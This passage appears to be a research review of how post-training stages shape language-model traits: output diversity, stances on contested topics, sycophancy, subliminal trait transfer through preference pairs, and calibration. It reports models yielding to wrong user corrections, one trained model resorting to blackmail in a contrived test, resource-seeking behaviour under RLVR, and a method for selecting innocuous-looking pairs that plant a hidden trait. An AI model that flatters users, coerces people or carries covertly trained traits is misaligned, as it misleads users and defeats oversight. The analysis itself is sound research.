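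Outside researchers can compare Olmo models from before and after each training stage, because the intermediate checkpoints are public. These comparisons take little compute, since they require no training. But each stage has its own objective, data, learning rate and starting model, and comparing checkpoints can't determine which of these caused a change. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), which compares public checkpoints of Olmo 2, describes such comparisons as observational for this reason. To test whether one factor caused a change, researchers have to retrain the stage with only that factor altered.

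Checkpoints from the ends of stages can also miss changes within a stage. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested Olmo 3 on 76 tasks for behaviour that would help with almost any goal, such as acquiring resources. The model showed it on 25% of tasks after SFT, 38% after DPO and 46% at step 200 of RLVR, but only about 12% at the end. Someone comparing only the end-of-stage checkpoints would conclude that RLVR suppressed the behaviour, when it may first have increased it. But the rise from 38% to 46% is only six tasks, so it could be noise.

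### Variety in Olmo 3's answers

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the diversity of responses from 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Each checkpoint generated 16 responses to every prompt. Another network turned each response into a vector that represents its meaning, and the main score was the average distance between these vectors. The score is 0 if all the responses mean the same thing and close to 1 if they are unrelated.

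The table shows how each stage changed this score, as a percentage of the base model's score, averaged over 15 tasks. Think and Instruct are the Olmo models described earlier. RL-Zero is a set of models made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
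| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

The Instruct row is easy to misread because its SFT stage started from the Think SFT checkpoint, not the base model. Think SFT had already reduced diversity to 38% of the base model's level, and Instruct's own SFT raised it to 62%.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data. Two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the Think examples, while the Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources. This explanation makes sense because SFT on narrow examples should produce a narrow model. But the Instruct stage also removed the written-out reasoning, and further SFT on almost any different text might have made the narrow model more varied. Karouzos and colleagues didn't retrain either stage with examples from more teacher models, so they can't rule out these other explanations.

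The effect of DPO also depends on earlier training. It removed little diversity from Think, perhaps because there was little left to remove, and Think and Instruct ended at similar levels. Results on individual tasks can also differ widely from the average. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, DPO raised Instruct's diversity from 61% to 82% of the base model's, and reinforcement learning then cut it to 45%.

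The 93% for RL-Zero is less impressive because these models also improved much less than Instruct and Think, and a method that barely changes a model will naturally preserve its variety. The RL-Zero models solved 50–61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A language model judged their stories better than the base model's about half the time.

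Think's written-out reasoning might make its answers similar. To check, the researchers made the Think models skip it, and they report that diversity did not recover on any task. Their figures support that claim for mathematics and code but not for summaries. For news summaries, skipping the reasoning raised the diversity score from 0.09 to 0.22, not far below the base model's 0.28. The summaries also got much worse, so some of the extra variety may just come from bad writing.

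### Lost errors and lost variety

When a model stops making mistakes, its answers become less varied, but little of value is lost. Karouzos and colleagues therefore calculated diversity twice, once over all 16 responses and once over only the correct ones. If post-training lowered the first score from 0.30 to 0.10 and the second from 0.20 to 0.08, for example, the drops would be 0.20 and 0.12, so 60% of the decline would remain with the errors excluded. The researchers count this part as genuine narrowing.

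The share was 83% for following precise instructions, 57–64% for mathematics, 38% for one programming test and less than 10% for another. A claim that post-training makes models repetitive could therefore be mostly right on one test and mostly wrong on another.

Narrowing reduces the benefit of majority voting, in which a system samples several answers and picks the most common one. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4. Think had little room to improve, so a comparison at equal accuracy is more informative. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and Think without its reasoning both scored about 49%. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and it gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for Think without its reasoning.

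In creative writing, which has no correct answers to separate out, diversity fell by 63% in both main lines, yet the judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Think's stories became more varied in wording but more similar in meaning. On questions about contested values, Think's diversity fell by 78%, but the measure can't show which opinions disappeared.

### Stances on contested questions

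Bhatia and colleagues measured opinions directly. They trained four base models, two from Llama 3 and two from Qwen3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At regular intervals during training, they asked each model 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, such as abortion and the death penalty. The model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. Averaging these probabilities gives a profile such as 50% support, 40% neutral and 10% oppose.

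They used two measures of change:

- **Drift magnitude** is the change in a stance's probability between the start and end of a stage. If support goes from 30% to 50%, the magnitude is 0.20.
- **Drift time** is the fraction of the stage that passes before the probability gets within the margin of error of its highest or lowest point.

SFT changed stances early in training, often by a large amount. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised its neutral answers on immigration by 0.38. Most of that change happened in the first tenth of training (drift time 0.09). Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and responses, did not make it more neutral but raised its support by 0.15.

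The datasets explain much of this difference. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 62% of a sample of those were refusals, which the researchers trace to GPT-3.5. In Alpaca, 67% of the relevant examples were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so the stances were an unintended result.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained these SFT models further with three preference methods, PPO, DPO and SimPO. They conclude that standard preference data causes "minimal to no value drift". The table gives the largest change in any of the three stances after training on UltraFeedback, a popular dataset of this kind.

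| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Immigration | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Climate change | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

Most of these changes are modest, but on climate change SimPO raised support by 27 percentage points, which is too much to call "minimal". SFT on Alpaca moved the Llama model less than that on immigration. The evidence supports the weaker claim that standard preference data usually changes stances less than SFT does.

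The two responses in a standard preference pair differ little in the values they express. To test whether that explains the small changes, the team had a large Qwen model write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. They trained some models with the supportive response as the chosen one and others with the labels reversed.

With these pairs, DPO changed the Llama model a great deal. On immigration, support rose by 0.53 when the chosen responses were supportive, and opposition rose by 0.46 when they were opposed. On abortion, the corresponding increases were 0.84 and 0.90. The abortion result is close to a complete reversal, although Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO moves a model only part of the way towards a stance it rarely took after SFT.

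The differences between the algorithms are harder to interpret. PPO changed this model's stances by at most 0.14, which the researchers attribute to its KL penalty. But in another of their models, PPO shifted one stance by 0.54. DPO also used a learning rate 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, so its larger effects may be partly due to the learning rate.

### Other evidence on where values come from

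Preference data that developers actually use can also change values substantially. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a 2026 study of Olmo 3 Instruct, ranked 265 values at each checkpoint using about 44,000 questions that set one value against another. The ranking changed a lot during Instruct's SFT and again during DPO, but little during reinforcement learning. Safety-related values rose in the ranking during SFT and fell during DPO.

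The 265 results are not independent, because many of the values favour refusing a request, and one change in how readily the model refuses can move dozens of them together. Their direction still agrees with Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, which reports that DPO on the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 preference data made models better overall but less robust to some harmful requests.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* tested the opposite possibility by applying only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then comparing the resulting models with the released ones. Their scores were very similar on tests of refusals, cheating and difficult ethical choices.

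This is stronger evidence than a comparison of checkpoints, because it shows directly that later stages weren't needed for those scores. But it doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining, as a reader of Google DeepMind's post pointed out. Another reader suggested that Gemini's reinforcement learning might simply be bad at teaching safety. The DeepMind team warns against applying the result to other model families.

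### Giving in to a wrong correction

The most thorough causal tests concern sycophancy, the tendency to please a user rather than tell the truth. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model could answer correctly. After each right answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit its mistake. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer.

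For Olmo 3 Instruct, the rate was 12.5% after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after RLVR. Most of the increase happened at the DPO stage, so the researchers retrained that stage from the same SFT checkpoint in several ways to find out why.

| Training after the SFT checkpoint | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| DPO on all the preference data | 31.6% |
| DPO on pairs selected by GPT-4.1 from a pool of models | 21.1% |
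| DPO on delta-learning pairs | 38.1% |
| DPO on delta-learning pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 21.3% |

The delta-learning pairs, which contrast Qwen3 32B with the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, had the largest effect.

Reversing the labels while keeping the prompts, responses and objective the same almost eliminated sycophancy, which is good evidence that the direction of the contrast matters. Reversal is not a cure, though, because the model learned to write like the weaker teacher. Its accuracy on the full set of questions fell from 56% after SFT to 39%, partly because many of its answers were too long-winded to score.

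SFT on the chosen responses raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did. Six other objectives that use both good and bad responses raised it to between 32% and 45%, so the effect isn't specific to DPO.

Not every DPO stage increases this trait. In the official checkpoints of Tülu 3, an earlier model from Olmo's developer, the rate fell from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO and 5.3% after RLVR. Blank and colleagues then kept the Tülu prompts but replaced the responses with new ones from the two Qwen models. Starting from the same SFT checkpoint and using the same objective, DPO on the new responses raised the rate to 27.0%.

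Olmo was already sycophantic before DPO, though. When the user proposed a specific wrong answer instead of only objecting, the SFT model gave in 97.5% of the time, and DPO hardly changed this rate. DPO made the model give in to vaguer objections as well.

### Why the student can exceed its teacher

Qwen3 32B gave in to 13.6% of the objections, but the student that learned from its responses gave in to 38.1%. The contrast between the two teachers might explain the student's higher rate, since copying Qwen3 32B's responses can't account for it.

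Suppose one response in a pair, A or B, comes from the chosen model C and the other from the rejected model R. By Bayes' rule, the probability that C wrote A is

p_C(A) × p_R(B) / [p_C(A) × p_R(B) + p_C(B) × p_R(A)]

which equals

σ(ln[p_C(A) / p_R(A)] − ln[p_C(B) / p_R(B)])

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with ln(p_C / p_R) as the reward. On-policy distillation uses almost the same reward, ln(teacher / reference), so DPO on such pairs is a kind of distillation with one teacher to imitate and another to avoid. With β = 1, the best policy is the student's original distribution multiplied by p_C / p_R and rescaled to sum to 1.

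For example, suppose the pairs include conversations in which a user objects, and the chosen teacher gives in 20% of the time, the rejected teacher 5% and the student 10%.

- Giving in: 0.10 × 0.20 / 0.05 = 0.40
- Holding firm: 0.90 × 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.758
- The student's new rate of giving in: 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.758) = 35%

SFT on the chosen teacher's responses would train the model toward 20%. DPO takes it past that teacher because it extends the difference between the two teachers, just as a small β can take a distilled student beyond its teacher.

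The formula leaves much unexplained, because Olmo's preference data contains almost no conversations of this kind. Only 4% of the pairs have more than one turn. The user corrects a fact in only 11 of about 260,000 pairs, and the model doesn't wrongly give in in any of those 11. A language-model judge found that chosen responses endorsed the user's view about as often as rejected ones did. When exactly one response endorsed a false claim, that response was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. Judging by their content alone, training on these pairs should make a model more likely to correct its users. The sycophancy must have come from some broader difference between the teachers' writing that affects how the student behaves in other situations.

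### Sycophancy or size

Blank and colleagues trained 15 more students on responses from different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. But larger models were often more sycophantic, and the chosen teacher was often the larger one, so the students might have learned something else that comes with size.

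Two pairs of teachers help distinguish between these explanations, because in both pairs the smaller teacher was more sycophantic. The first column gives each teacher's own sycophancy rate.

| Teachers | Student when the smaller teacher is chosen | Student when the larger teacher is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 7B (46.4%) and 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7%) and 14B (5.3%) | 6.6% | 24.5% |

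With the Olmo teachers, the student became more sycophantic when the more sycophantic teacher was chosen, as the theory predicts. With the Qwen teachers, the opposite happened, by a much wider margin. The Qwen teachers' rates are so close that the theory predicts only a small difference between the students, not an 18-point gap. Something else about larger teachers probably contributes. Students may be learning to revise an answer when asked, which is useful when the answer was wrong.

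### Hidden signals in ordinary pairs

Researchers had already seen traits pass between models through data that appeared unrelated, an effect called subliminal learning. In experiments described by Anthropic, a teacher model with a favourite animal generated sequences of numbers, and student models trained on those numbers came to prefer the same animal. The effect was not reliable when teacher and student had different base models. Olmo and Qwen have different base models, so subliminal learning is unlikely to explain the sycophancy result.

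Preference pairs can carry a trait further. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) introduced a way to select ordinary pairs so that they teach a chosen trait. They write a prompt that describes the trait and measure how much it changes a teacher's log-probability for each response:

score = change for the chosen response − change for the rejected response

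The pairs selected for DPO are those with the highest scores after adjusting for length. They look unrelated to the trait, but training on them produces it, even in students that differ from the teacher. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that such pairs strengthen the trait more than randomly selected ones do. It also describes a method for using the data to recover a prompt that reflects the hidden trait.

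A model can pass on a trait just by judging responses. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), a judge model with a favourite animal decided which responses were better, and student models trained on its decisions moved towards the same preference. Training with DPO transferred the preference more strongly than SFT for two of the three target animals, and a second round of training strengthened it.

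Blank and colleagues tried the selection method on Olmo's delta-learning pairs, with a prompt about yielding to social pressure. The selected pairs raised sycophancy by less than three points more than random pairs did, although the method worked on an older dataset. This is probably because the signal is spread through all the pairs. The sycophancy rate rose from 14.3% after training on 10,000 random pairs to 27.3% with 50,000 and 31.1% with 75,000. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible made little difference.

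Some unwanted traits are less widely spread. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* traced a different problem, which appeared at Olmo 2's DPO stage, to particular preference pairs. Removing those pairs before retraining greatly reduced the problem.

### Replacing responses instead of removing them

The effect of preference optimisation depends on the response pairs used, so the studies of values and sycophancy don't contradict each other. In Bhatia's experiments, the standard pairs contrasted responses with similar stances and mostly changed the model's stances little, while the synthetic pairs contrasted opposite stances and changed them a lot. Delta-learning pairs contrast responses from two very different models, so they can shift any trait on which those models differ, including traits the developer didn't consider. The diversity results show that the effect also depends on the model's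 state beforehand, since DPO can't remove variety that SFT has already removed.

The effects of SFT similarly depend on the teacher. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of Olmo's SFT prompts, with responses from different teachers. With responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model often expressed doubt that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Both traits largely disappeared with Olmo's original responses to the same prompts. A third trait, expressing distress when told repeatedly that it was wrong, depended more on the prompts than on the teacher.

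The doubt about dates came mainly from 734 prompts where one of the responses mentioned a date. Using Olmo's responses instead of Gemini's for just those prompts removed the doubt, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect, apparently because the model learned the same habit from Gemini's other responses. *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* reports a similar result for a simplified version of Olmo's SFT, where removing the examples that seemed responsible for a behaviour usually worked no better than removing random ones. For traits like these, changing the source of the responses is likely to work better than finding and removing bad examples.

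## Measurements of calibration before and after each stage

Post-training can also change calibration by accident, and researchers noticed this early because base models turned out to be well calibrated. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave Anthropic's base models multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability they assigned to each option's letter. The largest model's probabilities (52 billion parameters) closely matched how often the options were right, even on difficult logic questions. However, replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse.

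Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick experiment on a model after RLHF. It looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing its scores by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. If that temperature exactly restored the base model's probabilities, RLHF must have raised each of them to the power of 2.5 and rescaled them to sum to one. Probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% for four options would then become 92%, 6%, 1% and 1%, and the original probabilities could still be recovered from these numbers. The team warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that no temperature could reverse.

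OpenAI reported the same decline in GPT-4 a year later but, as noted earlier, not which stage caused it.

### Why next-token training can produce calibrated answers

Letter probabilities can't be used to measure a model's confidence when it answers in its own words. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) instead sampled 50 responses to each question, used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence, and checked whether that answer was right.

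Pretraining never mentions this kind of confidence, but there is a reason to expect it to be calibrated. Suppose that on some set of questions a base model's most common answer has a probability of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. Lowering that probability to 60%, and scaling up the other answers to fill the gap, would reduce the part of the loss that depends on the choice of answer:

- before: −0.6 × ln 0.7 − 0.4 × ln 0.3 = 0.696
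- after: −0.6 × ln 0.6 − 0.4 × ln 0.4 = 0.673

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They conjecture that pretraining makes all such adjustments that are easy for the network to learn.

To make the adjustment, the model must be able to predict, before it writes the first token, how likely it is to end up at each answer. That is plausible for the capital of Australia but much less so for a mathematics problem that the model solves step by step, so the argument doesn't extend to written-out reasoning. It also doesn't extend to DPO or reinforcement learning, which minimise a different loss. Calibration could survive SFT because SFT uses the same loss as pretraining.

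The team ran more than 650 evaluations on two sets of mathematics problems and two of trivia questions, with models from 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident.

By contrast, base models that reasoned step by step about mathematics were underconfident. Their samples often disagreed, but the most common answer was almost always right. An answer given by 30 of 50 samples has a confidence of 60%, which is much too low if such answers are nearly always correct.

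In one comparison that separates the stages, Nakkiran and colleagues tested Mistral 7B as a base model, after SFT, and after SFT followed by DPO. The base and SFT versions were fairly well calibrated, while the DPO version was clearly worse. This result fits the theory, but it comes from one model family and one set of training data. In their abstract, they attribute the poorer calibration to "RL instruction-tuning", although DPO involves no sampling during training and the other post-trained models had been through mixtures of methods.

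### Proposed causes of overconfidence

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites work by Leng and colleagues, who found that the reward models used in PPO often prefer confident responses whether or not they are correct. A policy trained on such a reward would learn to sound certain even when it is wrong, for example by answering "It is definitely Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. This could explain why stated confidence is poorly calibrated. It is a weaker explanation for changes in the probabilities of multiple-choice letters, where there is no wording to reward.

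Another proposal is that preference optimisation concentrates probability on one answer, which Xiao and colleagues call "preference collapse". The exact solution to the RLHF objective shows how this could happen. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.3 between two answers multiplies their odds by e³, or about 20, so a 60–40 split in favour of the higher-reward answer becomes 97–3. If the higher-reward answer is right on only 60% of such questions, the model is far too confident in giving it 97%.

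The decline in Mistral after DPO is consistent with this, but the effect of DPO depends on what the preference pairs contrast, as it does for values and sycophancy. Pairs about confidence can improve a model's confidence estimates. Liu and Wang's DPO stage for confidence, described earlier, raised AUROC from 0.605 to 0.648 on FactBench, a test of long factual answers, although ECE hardly changed.

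Benchmarks may also reward guessing, an argument that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, credit to Kalai and colleagues (2025). Most tests give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. If tests deducted one point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. With a three-point deduction, the threshold would be 75%. Ordinary RLVR creates the same incentive to guess as the benchmarks. But a model could guess and add that it is only 10% sure, so the argument explains why models rarely decline to answer better than it explains why their confidence is too high.

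Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether models assign higher confidence to an answer when the conversation presents it as the model's own. To separate the effect of training from that of the chat format, they first tested base and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU. The table gives the ECE averaged over the six models for three measures of confidence. For "probability of 'true'", they showed the model an answer and asked whether it was correct.

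| Measure of confidence | Base model | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Post-training accounts for most of the increase in each row, and the chat format adds a little. The bottom row is an exception to the usual claim that base models are well calibrated, since they were badly calibrated when they had to state a percentage.

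The researchers then placed the same answer in either the model's own turn or the user's turn, and asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. The stated percentage averaged 18 points higher when the answer was in the model's turn. Moving answers to the user's turn lowered ECE for nearly every model and measure, without retraining.

Part of that improvement may be an artefact. The researchers asked about all four options of every question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and anything that lowered confidence in every answer would lower ECE. The model also would not have chosen most of the answers placed in its turn. The experiment shows that the position of an answer affects confidence, but not whether a particular training stage causes this effect.

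### What verifiable rewards change

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO. Its average confidence, based on token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They conclude that RLVR damages calibration, but their averages over five mathematics tests are more mixed:

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
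| Token probability, before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| Token probability, after GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

After GRPO, ECE improved for both kinds of confidence because accuracy rose more than confidence did. AUROC got worse, meaning that confidence was less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. For stated confidence, AUROC fell close to 0.5, the score of a model that always states the same confidence.

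The paper relies instead on "positive calibration error", which counts only the groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy. For token probabilities, it rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By the paper's formula, this measure sums only some of the terms in ECE, so it can't exceed ECE, yet 0.362 is well above the ECE of 0.248. Perhaps the team averaged over only the overconfident answers, in which case the figure would measure how overconfident those answers were, but not how common they were.

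Finlay and colleagues provide clearer evidence of harm. They trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. The 7-billion-parameter model's ECE barely changed on similar mathematics problems, going from 0.208 to 0.211. But it rose from 0.419 to 0.609 on GPQA, a set of science questions outside the training subject, even though accuracy rose by three points.

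RLVR can raise a model's stated confidence even when the reward doesn't depend on confidence. If a model tends to state higher confidence when it is right, reinforcing its correct responses also reinforces stating high confidence. On unfamiliar questions, the model may still state high confidence even though it is less accurate.

Under RLVR, a policy that divides its probability between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" earns as much reward as one that always answers "Canberra". Ma and colleagues' stronger claim, that the best policy must put all its probability on a single response, is therefore wrong.

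### Why some starting models look poorly calibrated

The starting model in Ma's tables, labelled "Base", is the released Qwen3-8B with its long reasoning mode switched off. That model had already been through post-training, so its average ECE above 0.3 does not contradict the findings about base models.

The tests also differ in difficulty. When confidence was measured from token probabilities, the same starting model had an ECE of 0.075 on a set of MATH problems, where it got 85% right, and 0.461 on AIME 2024, where it got 27.5% right. A model that is nearly always confident will look well calibrated on an easy test and poorly calibrated on a hard one. Ma's model also works through each problem before answering, so Nakkiran's argument for calibration doesn't apply to it.

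The claim that base models are calibrated is best supported when they answer directly and their confidence is measured by token probabilities or agreement among sampled answers. It may not hold for percentages they state after long reasoning.

### Repairs and their cost in accuracy

RLCR, described earlier, extends the RLVR reward with a penalty for inaccurate stated confidence. Ma and colleagues argue that this creates a trade-off between calibration and accuracy. Their alternative, decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), applies the correctness reward only to the solution tokens and the confidence reward only to the tokens that state the model's confidence.

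DCPO's target for confidence combines the correctness of an answer with the success rate of its group of answers. If three of eight answers are right and both parts are weighted equally, the target is 0.69 for a right answer and 0.19 for a wrong one. Including the group's success rate makes the target less noisy, while including the individual result keeps the target higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

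| Method, with Qwen3-8B | Accuracy on five mathematics tests | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| GRPO, confidence from a separate classifier | 60.4% | 0.271 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

Ma and colleagues found that RLCR's accuracy was 4.3 points lower than DCPO's. The GRPO model lost three points when it had to state its confidence, so RLCR was only about one point less accurate than GRPO in the same format. DCPO may be more accurate because it also avoids the loss from the format.

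The theoretical argument for a conflict between accuracy and calibration is also weakened by an assumption that doesn't match RLCR. Ma and colleagues prove that in an overconfident model, the update that raises accuracy works against the update that improves calibration. They treat accuracy as a fixed target while the policy changes, so the model can lower its average confidence by favouring its less confident responses, which are more often wrong. RLCR instead compares the confidence of each response with that response's own correctness. If right answers come with 95% confidence and wrong ones with 85%, the penalties are 0.0025 and 0.7225, so the calibration term also rewards right answers over wrong ones.

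Finlay and colleagues compared several methods from the same starting checkpoints. Their own method, CALIBER, has the model state its confidence before and after reasoning. The target for the first statement is the group's success rate, and the target for the second is whether the particular answer is right. Their simplified version of DCPO keeps the mixed target but doesn't separate the rewards by token.

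| Method, with the 30-billion-parameter model | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics ECE | GPQA accuracy | GPQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 75.1% | 0.137 | 54.0% | 0.248 |
| RLVR | 83.3% | 0.162 | 59.9% | 0.400 |
| RLCR | 82.6% | 0.029 | 42.8% | 0.130 |
| Simplified DCPO | 81.7% | 0.027 | 55.7% | 0.100 |
| CALIBER | 81.7% | 0.022 | 58.0% | 0.025 |

RLCR lost almost no accuracy on mathematics but ended 17 points below RLVR on GPQA. The 7-billion-parameter model showed no such loss, so the gap may be an accident of one run, but it is a reason to check accuracy outside the training subject. The GPQA columns also give the fairer comparison, because the team chose each method's checkpoint by its calibration on the mathematics test itself.

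A low ECE was not always useful. Another method in the comparison, which asked the model for its confidence only before reasoning, reached an ECE of 0.023 on mathematics with an AUROC of 0.508. Its confidence scores roughly matched the model's overall accuracy but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Correcting confidence after training doesn't reduce accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Jin and colleagues tested how well temperature scaling transfers in four models trained with DPO or RLHF. For a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a temperature fitted on matching questions reduced ECE from 0.178 to 0.022, but one fitted on a different domain raised it to 0.251. The transferred temperature improved calibration in two of the four models and worsened it in the other two, so the success of a single temperature in Kadavath's experiment doesn't seem to generalize.

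Jin's team instead fine-tuned the models to spread their probability more evenly while still fitting the training examples. This lowered ECE on multiple-choice questions for all four models, even though the training data was general instructions. Accuracy changed by less than 2.5 points for three of them, but Mistral 7B's fell substantially, from 59.8% to 51.6%.

### Calibration after distillation

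The best recent measurements concern self-distillation, in which the teacher sees information that the student lacks. Zhang and colleagues tested two such methods on Qwen3-8B and Olmo 3 7B Instruct, with science questions and tool use. Average stated confidence rose in all eight comparisons, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them narrowed each time. On science questions, for example, Olmo's gap fell from 49 points to 43 with one method and 32 with the other. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a trap of "severe overconfidence", but the models were already severely overconfident before distillation, and much of that overconfidence remained afterward.

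Their repair, which replaces the stated confidence with the student's own success rate, narrowed the gap in every comparison. With one of the methods, Qwen's gap in tool use fell from 32 points to less than one. Accuracy never fell by more than half a point and sometimes rose by more than four. The repair has a better record than most repairs to reinforcement learning, but it needs a way to check answers during training.

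*Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses distillation to teach calibration. After supervised training, a smaller student model writes out its reasoning, rates how reliable that reasoning is and then gives an answer. A stronger teacher model scores the student's tokens. This might avoid some of the usual mismatch between teacher and student, because the teacher can assess the reliability of the student's own reasoning. But a student that can't detect its own errors may still learn only the teacher's way of expressing doubt.

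### A stage, an objective or a check

Some developers give calibration its own training stage. Liu and Wang measured calibration after each step of their training, making their work one of the few real tests of calibration by stage. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on writing biographies.

| After | Accuracy of claims | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 51.5% | 0.361 | 0.620 |
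| GRPO for format and relevance | 49.2% | 0.438 | 0.618 |
| DPO on confidence | 64.7% | 0.195 | 0.688 |
| GRPO for factual accuracy | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.676 |

The calibration stage made a large difference, and the final stage did little harm because its updates excluded the confidence tokens. On FactBench, a single GRPO stage with a joint reward was nearly as accurate as the full sequence (83.9% against 84.4%), but its AUROC was lower (0.620 against 0.667).

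CALIBER also had to be trained in stages because of a problem specific to GRPO. If all eight responses to a question begin by stating 60% confidence and three turn out to be right, each response earns the same reward for its initial confidence, so that reward contributes nothing to the advantages. With the smaller model, Finlay and colleagues therefore trained only initial confidence for the first 400 of 500 steps, until the model's estimates varied enough for GRPO to compare them.

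DCPO, by contrast, trains accuracy and confidence together, using separate tokens for each. Calibration can therefore be trained alongside other objectives without its own stage, provided the updates for accuracy don't outweigh or overwrite it.

It still makes most sense to treat calibration as a check on every stage. DPO and RLVR can change it even when their objectives don't include confidence, and later training may undo an earlier fix. The check should cover the kind of confidence users will see, include subjects outside the training data, and report AUROC or a similar measure alongside ECE. Otherwise, a rise in accuracy can hide that the model's uncertainty has become less informative, as it did in Ma's experiment.

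### What guessing rates measure

Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the reports and model cards for nine major model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The GPT-4 report did include them, but later releases didn't.

There is more public information about guessing. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

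The firm calls this the "hallucination rate", and it is calculated as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

The guessing rate is not a calibration error, because its formula contains no measure of confidence. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines the other 20. Its guessing rate is 50% whatever confidence it states, but its ECE is zero if it states 75% confidence in each of its 80 answers and 0.25 if it states 100%.

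The rate also does not account for how often the model is right. A model that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and the other five wrongly has a rate of 100%, and one that declines every question has a rate of zero.

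## Whether alignment training survives later training

Training for other purposes can undo a model's alignment as well as its calibration. Post-training would be much simpler if developers could align a model once and then teach it other skills without having to align it again. Whether this is possible depends on how deeply alignment training changes the model and what the later stages reward.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

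The best-known claim that alignment is shallow comes from *LIMA* (2023). Its superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model. The researchers ran SFT on a 65-billion-parameter Llama model with only 1,000 examples, which paired widely varied prompts with responses that all had the style of a helpful assistant. On 300 test prompts, people rated the model's responses as equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time.

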